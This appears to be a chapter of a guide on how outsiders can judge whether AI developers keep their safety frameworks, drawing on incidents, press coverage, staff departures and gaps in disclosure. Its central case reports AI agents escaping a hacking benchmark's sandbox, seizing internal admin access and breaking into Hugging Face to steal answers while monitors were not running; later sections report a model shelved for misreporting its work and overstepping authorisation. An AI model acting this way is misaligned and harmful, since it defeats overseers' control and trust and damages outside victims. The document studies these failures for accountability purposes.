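New evidence also affects what a developer can honestly keep saying. A company that repeats a safety claim after being sent strong evidence against the claim will find it harder to use the good-faith exception in California's SB 53.

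### Limits on outside testers

The public can't test some claims. The AI Security Institute noted that the models in an earlier cyber test were not commercially available in the configurations it used, which had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider therefore can't simply buy the set-up needed to measure a model's full hacking ability. Testing can also be expensive: a single set of ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 at the reported effort levels.

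The developer's safeguards may also react to the tester. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, and an account that sends dozens of hacking requests is likely to look higher risk. The system may then refuse later requests more readily than early ones, making the safeguards seem stronger than they are for a new user. Testers should record the order of their requests and compare early results with late ones.

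Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a tester without the company's permission may lose their account partway through. Testing a claim about a model's hacking ability on someone else's system without consent is also a crime in many countries, so researchers use simulated networks or machines they own. Nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a model's instructions work. For the most dangerous subjects, outsiders have to rely on expert judgement of what the model wrote, and they should publish their results without the instructions or the method used to get them from the model.

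## Comparing incidents with framework thresholds

Outsiders can't test a model that a developer never releases, and the developer decides what to publish about it. But when such a model harms someone, the victim has its own logs, suppliers and customers may have theirs, and authorities can demand records that the developer would rather keep private. An incident can therefore reveal more than a planned disclosure.

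To judge from an incident whether a developer followed its framework, an observer first works out the order of events and who disclosed each one and when. The observer then compares each element of the threshold with what the model did, before asking whether the developer broke a rule. An alarming attack may not meet the threshold, and even when a model does meet it, the developer may not yet have done anything wrong.

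### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not know who was behind the agents or which model they ran on, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

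Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

At the end of July, Hugging Face, the victim, had published far more about the hack than OpenAI, the developer. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares Hugging Face's 23-page timeline with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its statement a day later. OpenAI had contributed to the timeline and promised a report of its own. That report, published on August 26, runs to more than 30 pages and begins its account two months earlier.

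| Date | Event | Where it is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent get internet access it should not have | OpenAI, August 26 |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | OpenAI, August 26 |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI, August 26 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI, August 26 |
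| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, July 16 and 27 |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation | OpenAI, August 26 |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that their records match | OpenAI, August 26 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the unreleased model | OpenAI, August 26 |

The accounts give different lengths for the attack. Hugging Face's timeline starts on July 9, while OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, describes an attack of roughly two and a half days. The dates are compatible if July 9 marks the start of preparations elsewhere.

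A more important difference is how OpenAI found out about the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, accordingly reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Though not false, the first statement made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

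The warning signs also became public late. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what another team had seen in May. Someone who judged OpenAI's conduct only by the July statement would have missed this.

### Comparing the attack with the Critical threshold

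Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the exploit condition if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems. It meets the attack condition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

| Element | Known facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
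| **Exploit condition:** working zero-day exploits | The agents found and used several | Yes |
| "of all severity levels" | The wording is unclear | Disputed |
| in many hardened, critical, real-world systems | The agents broke into a handful of systems | Not shown |
| without human intervention | Both companies describe the agents as acting on their own | Yes |
| **Attack condition:** a novel strategy, carried out from start to finish | The agents combined new flaws and took private data | Probably |
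| against hardened targets | The targets were OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face | Arguable |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | OpenAI set a hacking test, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan in July that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. But he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since a model might first have to produce a more severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. OpenAI's technical report later showed that agents gained deep control of an OpenAI machine through a kernel flaw, but that flaw was already public, so it was not a zero-day and does not settle Johnston's question.

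The attack condition fits the facts better. The framework gives "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control" as examples of novel operations. Command-and-control means directing machines that an attacker has taken over. The agents used zero-days and sent commands to Hugging Face's servers through a public dataset.

The main doubt is whether the targets were hardened. Hugging Face afterwards closed the flaws in its data-processing system and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that its defences had gaps. OpenAI had called its own test environment "highly isolated". To argue that this environment was not hardened either, it would have to concede that it had tested dangerous models behind weak barriers. California calls the environment "flawed and exploitable", but the weaker the barriers were, the less the escape shows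 about the models' abilities.

The fact that the agents worked together would also be a weak defence for OpenAI, even though the threshold refers to what a model can do. OpenAI found that the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than one could have alone, but most of the important work came from copies of one model, and a real attacker could run many copies too.

Each model needs a separate comparison because the unreleased model did most of the original work, while GPT-5.6 Sol's agents mainly reused credentials and methods that other agents had found. The incident therefore gives little reason to move GPT-5.6 Sol from High to Critical. The unreleased model probably met the attack condition, but the public evidence does not show that it met the exploit condition.

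OpenAI has not accepted that conclusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked publicly whether the company disputed the Critical designation. When Nolan asked OpenAI specific questions about it, a spokesperson replied only that a thorough review was under way. That was a reasonable answer four days after the disclosure, and it is weak evidence either way. On July 28, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. On September 1, it described a different model as the first it was designating Critical, which implies that it never gave the July model that rating. OpenAI did not explain why in that announcement or in its August 26 post.

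### Whether OpenAI broke a rule in July

If the unreleased model was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt its development. According to the technical report, OpenAI shut down the model's family by July 23, apart from one version it found later, and ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives on July 25. Nolan's article, in which experts argued that the company should have paused development, came out the same day. The public learned on July 28 that OpenAI had deactivated the model, and learned the exact dates a month later.

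The framework sets no deadline for recognising that a model is Critical, so a delay of a few days after July 20 is hard to call a breach. One compromised service is far from the Critical threshold, and OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym to measure whether a model has reached it. Both points weaken the argument that OpenAI should have reconsidered the model's rating on July 5, when it found the compromised service.

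A complaint may have a better basis in the duty disputed in February, which requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of High models. OpenAI argued then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but that argument is much harder to repeat after agents worked unsupervised for days. OpenAI also concedes that the monitors it used on other internal work did not run on these evaluations. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model.

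OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a deployment, or that a research prototype with few users was not in large-scale use. The framework doesn't clearly define "deployment" or "large-scale". The incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but whether OpenAI broke the High rule depends on what counts as large-scale internal deployment.

The rule on Critical models, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development", also doesn't specify whether this covers a model's close relatives. OpenAI has repeatedly said that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The technical report is consistent with this, but adds that on July 19 a different model from Astra's family regained administrator access inside OpenAI, using material left over from the earlier activity.

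### Astra and the August pause

Sources disagree about whether Astra had reached Critical in August, partly because OpenAI's own wording changed:

| Date | OpenAI's position on Astra | Work on the model |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI pauses activities that do not yet meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Astra "may meet" the threshold | Smaller training runs continue, and the largest planned run is on hold |
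| September 1 | Astra "meets" the threshold | The large run has restarted, and OpenAI considers the safeguards good enough for release |

The first two positions come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 18, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its post that day, although Pachocki may have spoken more firmly at the press briefing. OpenAI's wording is therefore the better one to quote when dating the duty to halt.

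OpenAI's evidence for the final rating also bears on the July dispute. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could turn unknown flaws into full attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, which were better defended than the July targets. But OpenAI did not publish results for "many" critical systems, and it left the phrase "all severity levels" out of its plain-language summary of the threshold. It seems to have inferred a general ability from a few strong examples. Critics can fairly ask why it did not reason the same way about the model that broke into Hugging Face.

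The two-week pause was different from the halt that the framework requires. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models meant for release, and OpenAI announced it on August 18, after it had ended. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "for two weeks after" the Hugging Face incident, but gave no dates. If the pause began within a day or two of July 21, it ended before OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical.

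The length of the pause doesn't matter under the framework anyway. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This has two consequences:

- If OpenAI had specified those standards by the time Astra reached Critical, the clause did not require any halt, and the partial pause went beyond it.
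- If it had not, then continuing even some of Astra's development broke the clause, however much other work OpenAI had stopped.

OpenAI's posts give some support to the first possibility. On August 7 it listed stricter controls it was putting in place, and on August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It did not call these a Critical standard or say when it adopted one. It is also uncertain when the duty began, because the clause applies to a model that reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not say until September 1 that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless described the August slowdown as required by the framework.

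On this evidence, OpenAI may well have followed the clause, but outsiders can't establish that it did. They would need to know when it settled the standards and which Astra work continued until then. The clause is also easy to satisfy, since specifying a standard is much less work than meeting it. A more demanding passage in the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra's safeguards met this standard for release. It did not claim that they had met it throughout August, when many workloads had not yet been moved to more secure systems.

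OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework because it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. According to Constantin, outside organisations were to take part.

### Which parts of OpenAI's account outsiders can confirm

Hugging Face's logs independently support the most serious facts, including when the agents broke in and what they reached. JFrog has confirmed that the agents exploited its software to get online. Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. Modal, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had used an application run by one of its customers.

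Victims' accounts of incidents can also contain mistakes. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face had revised its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own report on the models' behaviour. Their report is better evidence of that behaviour than OpenAI's word, although OpenAI arranged their access. How the models behaved is a separate question from whether OpenAI followed its framework. The security company CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

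Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed its account of deactivating the model, pausing training and monitoring Astra in response. Its claim that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face also rests on its own statements. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight for the investigation, so detecting this attack may not be a fair test of how the monitors would handle a new kind of attack.

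Prosecutors may be able to fill some of these gaps. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California opened a formal investigation, then served its own subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

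These are allegations, and those that repeat facts from OpenAI's own report don't independently confirm them. Internal messages and meeting records would be more useful if they came out in court, but the lawsuit may end without a ruling on the framework. The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

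Even then, the court might judge OpenAI by its separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, instead of the Preparedness Framework. The compliance document covers released models, and internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The July incident looks like one of those cases.

### Why counting incidents is misleading

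Public incidents are rare, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a developer follows its framework. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10% of developers that break their frameworks have a public incident in a given year, compared with 4% of those that follow them. An incident would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise a 20% probability of a breach to about 38%. A year without one would have a ratio of 90/96, or about 0.94, and lower the same 20% only to about 19%.

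Developers also differ in what share of their incidents they detect and publish. Imagine that one company has four incidents, detects three and publishes all three, while another has ten, detects two and publishes one. The first company would have three times as many incidents on its public record, even though the second is more dangerous and less open.

This problem affects any comparison of the companies in 2026. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A developer that has reported no such incident may have better safeguards, or it may run fewer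 dangerous tests, watch them less closely or not disclose the results.

An incident with an outside victim is less open to this bias because the developer doesn't fully control whether it becomes public. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, and Hugging Face's records contained OpenAI's hostname. OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its involvement secret, so its announcement is weak evidence of how open it would be when nobody else had the logs. Kahn and Forlini describe a more informative disclosure from the same week, in which OpenAI reported that the unreleased model had also escaped from its test environment on other occasions without breaking into any other company. Outsiders would have had almost no way to discover those escapes.

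## Using press reports, leaks and staff changes

The public often hears about the private steps of a safety framework only because an employee talked to a reporter. The reporter knows who the source is and may have seen supporting records, but readers have only the published story.

### How to read an anonymous account

Documents are usually better evidence than memories. An email or a test log records dates and wording before anyone has a reason to defend the decision, while people who look back on a stressful launch may misjudge how long things took. But a document can be a draft or one side of an argument, and the reporter chooses which lines to quote. For example, a leaked email from a tester complaining about a short deadline does not prove that the company skipped a required test.

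When a story relies on people's accounts, the most useful detail is what each person could have seen, which may be very little inside a large company. In April 2025, a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were heavily siloed and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Someone in that position could sincerely say that they never saw a test happen, even though another team ran it, or that everything seemed fine, even if it wasn't.

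The number of sources matters less than their independence. Three colleagues who heard about a decision from the same manager add little to what the manager knew, and several articles can rest on one interview. Suppose, for illustration, that one account has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of a breach from 20% to 43%. Five such accounts would raise it to 98% if they were independent, but five articles repeating the first account would leave it at 43%.

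Readers can usually trace a story to its origin by following its attributions back to an outlet that credits nobody else. They should then check whether the later stories add anything, such as a new document or a witness from a different team. If the later stories have only the same quotations and numbers, they are copies.

Articles that repeat another outlet's reporting also tend to drop its qualifications. In July 2024, The Washington Post wrote that OpenAI's framework called for human evaluators if the risks were high enough. The Washington Examiner's follow-up, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, left out that condition and said the release had "required" them. Someone who relied on the second article could accuse OpenAI of skipping a step that its framework might not have demanded.

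A good news story also includes the company's reply. Readers should compare the reply with the exact allegation, because a company can truthfully deny cutting corners without denying that it hurried.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, covered OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. Three people, unnamed because they feared retaliation, said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the work into one week. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process."

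The story's most valuable source is a fourth unnamed person, who represented OpenAI's preparedness team and had helped arrange the tests. This person defended the company but confirmed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". The confirmation is stronger evidence than another critic's account would have been, because it came from someone with first-hand knowledge who sided with the company.

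| Question | OpenAI's critics | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests take one week? | Yes | Yes |
| Was that enough? | One said the company had "failed at the process" | The representative said the team had time to complete the tests |
| Could a bad result have changed the launch? | One said leaders had planned the party in advance | The representative said there was a fallback plan |

According to the representative, company leaders agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities. If this is accurate, the short schedule was less careless than the party makes it look. But the only evidence for the fallback plan is one person's word, and a written record from April would be much better evidence.

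The story also cites William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his comment is evidence about OpenAI's earlier habits but cannot confirm what happened in May.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. Held added that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

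The framework then in force was the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on December 18, 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It called for evaluations at certain points in a model's development but set no minimum length for them, so testing GPT-4o in one week was not in itself a breach. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI skipped a required evaluation or released the model before the required people had considered the results.

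The representative said the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time for its required review of the results. A hurried review is a fair reason to doubt the quality of the decision, but it still counts as a review, and the Post did not report that the group had skipped it.

### The Financial Times on shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the FT's comparison with GPT-4, which had six months of testing, and quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

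JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. Eight is a large number of sources for a story of this kind, but the two groups could see different things. An outside tester knows when OpenAI granted access and when it wanted the results, but may not know how long OpenAI's own staff had already been testing the model. A few days of outside access could follow weeks of internal work, so the eight people may not all know the total testing time.

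Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* both credit the Financial Times for their central claim, so they are useful for finding the original story but do not make it more likely to be true.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is a plausible reason for a shorter schedule, since software can run thousands of questions overnight. Automation is a less convincing reason to shorten work that depends on people, such as experts' attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

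When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. That version is dated April 15, a few days after the story came out, so the beta version governed the tests that the eight people described. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "clearer operational guidance" on how the company evaluates models, but the new version has no minimum testing time either. OpenAI can therefore comply with a short test, as long as it is the one the framework requires.

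The story is harder to reconcile with Held's statement nine months earlier about allowing more time. But Held didn't say how much more, and was speaking to the press, not making a commitment in the framework. If OpenAI did shorten its testing again, critics have good grounds to question its reliability, but to allege a breach of the framework they would need to identify a test that the short schedule made impossible.

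### A headline that Fortune changed

Reporters can also get the balance of a story wrong even when every document is public. On February 10, 2026, Fortune covered The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had violated its safety framework and California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune updated the article the same day. According to a note at the end, it changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's statement higher in the story.

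The note also describes a clarification of substance, about the purpose of OpenAI's comment in the system card on the framework's wording.

The update did not withdraw the allegation. Nolan's article still opens by saying that OpenAI "may have violated" the law, and it still reports The Midas Project's reasons, so the change does not prove that the accusation was false. Fortune's first headline was not its own finding either, because Fortune was reporting a watchdog's claim.

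The correction note does not include the old headline, which other sites or social media posts may keep repeating. It is worth checking the original page for updates before citing a story. A prompt, specific correction counts in a newsroom's favour, since an outlet that never publishes corrections may be leaving its errors in place.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Press reports can also suggest that a developer is following its framework. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, 2026, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission,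 sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. A named official directly responsible for the subject is a much better source than an unnamed colleague, and Jain was admitting a fault in the company's own product.

Many outlets soon ran the story, but Jain was the source for nearly all of the coverage. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) draws on the Journal and The Washington Post, which also quoted Jain. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) credits The New York Times, and Ray's article cites the same newspaper's report of what Jain said. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) refers to a statement OpenAI shared with journalists.

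One source is enough to confirm the cancellation, because OpenAI decides what it releases, but it is weaker evidence for the test results and the reason for the decision. Readers have Jain's summary of the results, but not the scores or the score needed to pass.

It is also unclear which rule the model failed. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. In the quoted statements, no one links this bar to the Preparedness Framework, whose three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two could plausibly be connected, because a more deceptive model could fail the framework's requirement for misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI may have used a separate standard.

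The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI tested the model's alignment before release and that a bad result could stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI followed a particular duty in its framework.

Several other motives could have led to the same decision:

- **Product quality:** Customers would have little use for a coding agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, even if it posed no severe risk.
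- **Public pressure:** Kobie lists recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents breached Australian and American government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Another failure would have been especially damaging.
- **Investors:** Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected public share offerings. A company in that position might want to look careful.
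- **Publicity:** Some people would say that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were, as Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, predicted.

Jackson gives good reasons to doubt the publicity explanation. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI gave up the new model a day before its annual developer event. The other motives are harder to dismiss, and they could have coexisted with a sincere concern about safety. Motive doesn't affect a finding on adherence, because a developer that follows a rule for fear of bad press has still followed it. Motive does help predict whether the developer will follow the rule again when it has more to lose by following it.

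The announcement also covers less than the word "shelved" may suggest. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to keep building future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a public launch also doesn't establish that staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, where some of the framework's duties still apply. A reporter could usefully have asked who still had access to the model and under what safeguards.

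A company also has much more reason to talk about a release it cancelled after a bad test than one it approved after a similar result. One cancellation therefore does not show how often OpenAI's tests change its decisions.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

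That month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it promised. Two days later, another Fortune article (2024) mentioned the same failure in passing, without the words "sources say". This made the claim sound firmer, but the article offered no new evidence for it.

People on the team would have known whether they were getting the computing power they asked for, so the report deserves some weight. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because more than three of the four years remained and OpenAI had pledged the computing power to a research problem, which it could in principle have assigned to other staff. To find out, outsiders would need the company's records of how it allocated computing power and a list of the projects it counted towards the pledge.

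Even if OpenAI had clearly broken the pledge, it would not have breached its safety framework. It made the pledge five months before it published the Preparedness Framework, which assigned model evaluations to a different team. The end of Superalignment is better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether it followed the framework. So is Leike's public statement on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This is a serious criticism from a well-informed insider, but he did not name a duty that OpenAI had failed to perform.

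The dates of departures can mislead as well. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after it launched GPT-4o, so he might seem to have resigned in protest at the launch. But he had been absent from the company since the previous November, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive after a failed attempt to remove him.

### When an empty post matters

Staff changes help show whether a developer is following its framework mainly when the framework gives a duty to the post or team affected. For example, Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose revisions together with the chief executive. If Anthropic revised the policy while nobody held that post or was acting in it, it could not have followed the procedure. Losing ten researchers who have no role in the procedure might harm safety more without breaking any rule.

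At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is the body to watch. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that the company's top official for catastrophic risk had stepped down. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had already been leading the group for two months. Critics can reasonably complain that the change received little publicity, but the group had a leader. To show that OpenAI had not followed its framework, they would have to find a decision that the group was supposed to consider and did not.

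Later staff changes need the same check. In December 2025, Altman publicly advertised for a head of preparedness, which shows that OpenAI wanted to fill the post but not that its tests had stopped in the meantime. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he expressed broad worries about the state of the world and the difficulty of acting on one's values, but he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy. Several people who worked on safety at xAI announced around the start of 2026 that they were leaving. Their departures would be evidence about whether xAI followed its framework if the framework had given one of them a duty that nobody took over.

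Most staff changes have ordinary explanations. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of specialists, so people leave for better pay or a different research agenda, and some leave because they are exhausted. A company may close a safety team to save money, or to place its members with the engineers who build the models, where they might have more influence. It may advertise a job because a post is empty, a team is growing, or it expects someone to leave. Because these changes happen often at companies that follow their frameworks, each one alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

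A cluster of departures from the team that runs required tests would be more informative, particularly if those leaving gave specific and consistent reasons. Even then, the next system card may be better evidence. If it reports the required tests in as much detail as before, somebody probably did the work. If a test disappears from the card soon after the people who ran it have left, a reporter can ask the company about that test and call those former employees.

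## Interpreting silence and missing documents

When a test disappears from a system card, or a developer ignores a question about it, how much outsiders can infer depends partly on what the developer normally publishes. If the developer had a duty to speak, its silence may itself be a breach.

| Kind of silence | Example | When a duty to speak exists | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a model card | When a law, pledge or framework covers the release | The developer's earlier releases |
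| Missing risk category | xAI did not test Grok 4's radiological or nuclear abilities | When the framework promises results for that category | The developer's previous card |
| Redaction | Anthropic removed passages from its risk reports | When a law such as SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify its cuts | Similar details in earlier documents |
| Unnamed tester | Google credited "third party external testers" | When the developer has promised to explain outsiders' role | Testers it named for earlier models |
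| Unanswered question | Google did not say whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seldom, unless a pledge covers the subject | Its replies to similar questions |

Other companies' habits are a less useful comparison. Transformer pointed out that Google, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had released no system card with its model. That is a fair criticism of Google's openness, but it is weak evidence that Google had skipped its tests.

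Some developers say in advance what they will publish, which makes later gaps easier to spot. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the short first card from April 16, promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Detailed results followed twelve days later. If none had appeared for a year, outsiders could have cited that promise.

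A published model card can still omit information and leave readers to interpret the omission. An AI governance expert called Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Developers sometimes explain a gap. In the Grok 4 card, xAI wrote that it had not evaluated radiological or nuclear abilities, and argued that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the raw materials. Readers can dispute this reasoning, but xAI did disclose the gap. It left other gaps in the same card unexplained. For example, xAI explained why it did not run one jailbreak test on its web app, but not why it reported the honesty, political bias and sycophancy results only for the version it sells to software developers. Such gaps are worth asking about, although they may mean only that xAI thought one set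 of results was enough.

### Why buyers should suspect a silent seller

Two economics papers from 1981 argue that people with good news will publish it, so everyone else should treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing.

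Buyers assume that a silent seller has no apples, because a seller with three could truthfully claim "at least three". If the seller claims "at least six", buyers assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesperson who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesperson does best by disclosing everything.

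Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can choose whether to disclose them:

1. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 disclose. The silent students then average 2.9, and employers treat each of them as a 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by disclosing. After they do, the silent average falls to 2.45.
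3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose for the same reason, and the average falls to 2.225.

After n rounds, the average grade of the silent students is 2.0 + 1.8/2ⁿ, which approaches 2.0. Eventually, only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain by disclosing.

If the same reasoning applied to AI developers, the company with the best safety results would publish first. The company with the next-best results would then publish to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on, until silence implied the worst results.

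Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesperson reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. The same assumption is useful when reading a long system card. If a developer ran thirty comparable tests and was free to choose which ten to report, readers should assume that the other twenty went no better than the weakest of the ten.

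### Where the argument breaks down

The argument depends on three assumptions: that sellers lose nothing by disclosing, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. All three are often false for AI developers.

Disclosure takes staff time and can help competitors or attackers. In a model from 1983 that Smith explains, a firm discloses only results above a cut-off T, which satisfies:

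T − cost of disclosure = average of all results below T

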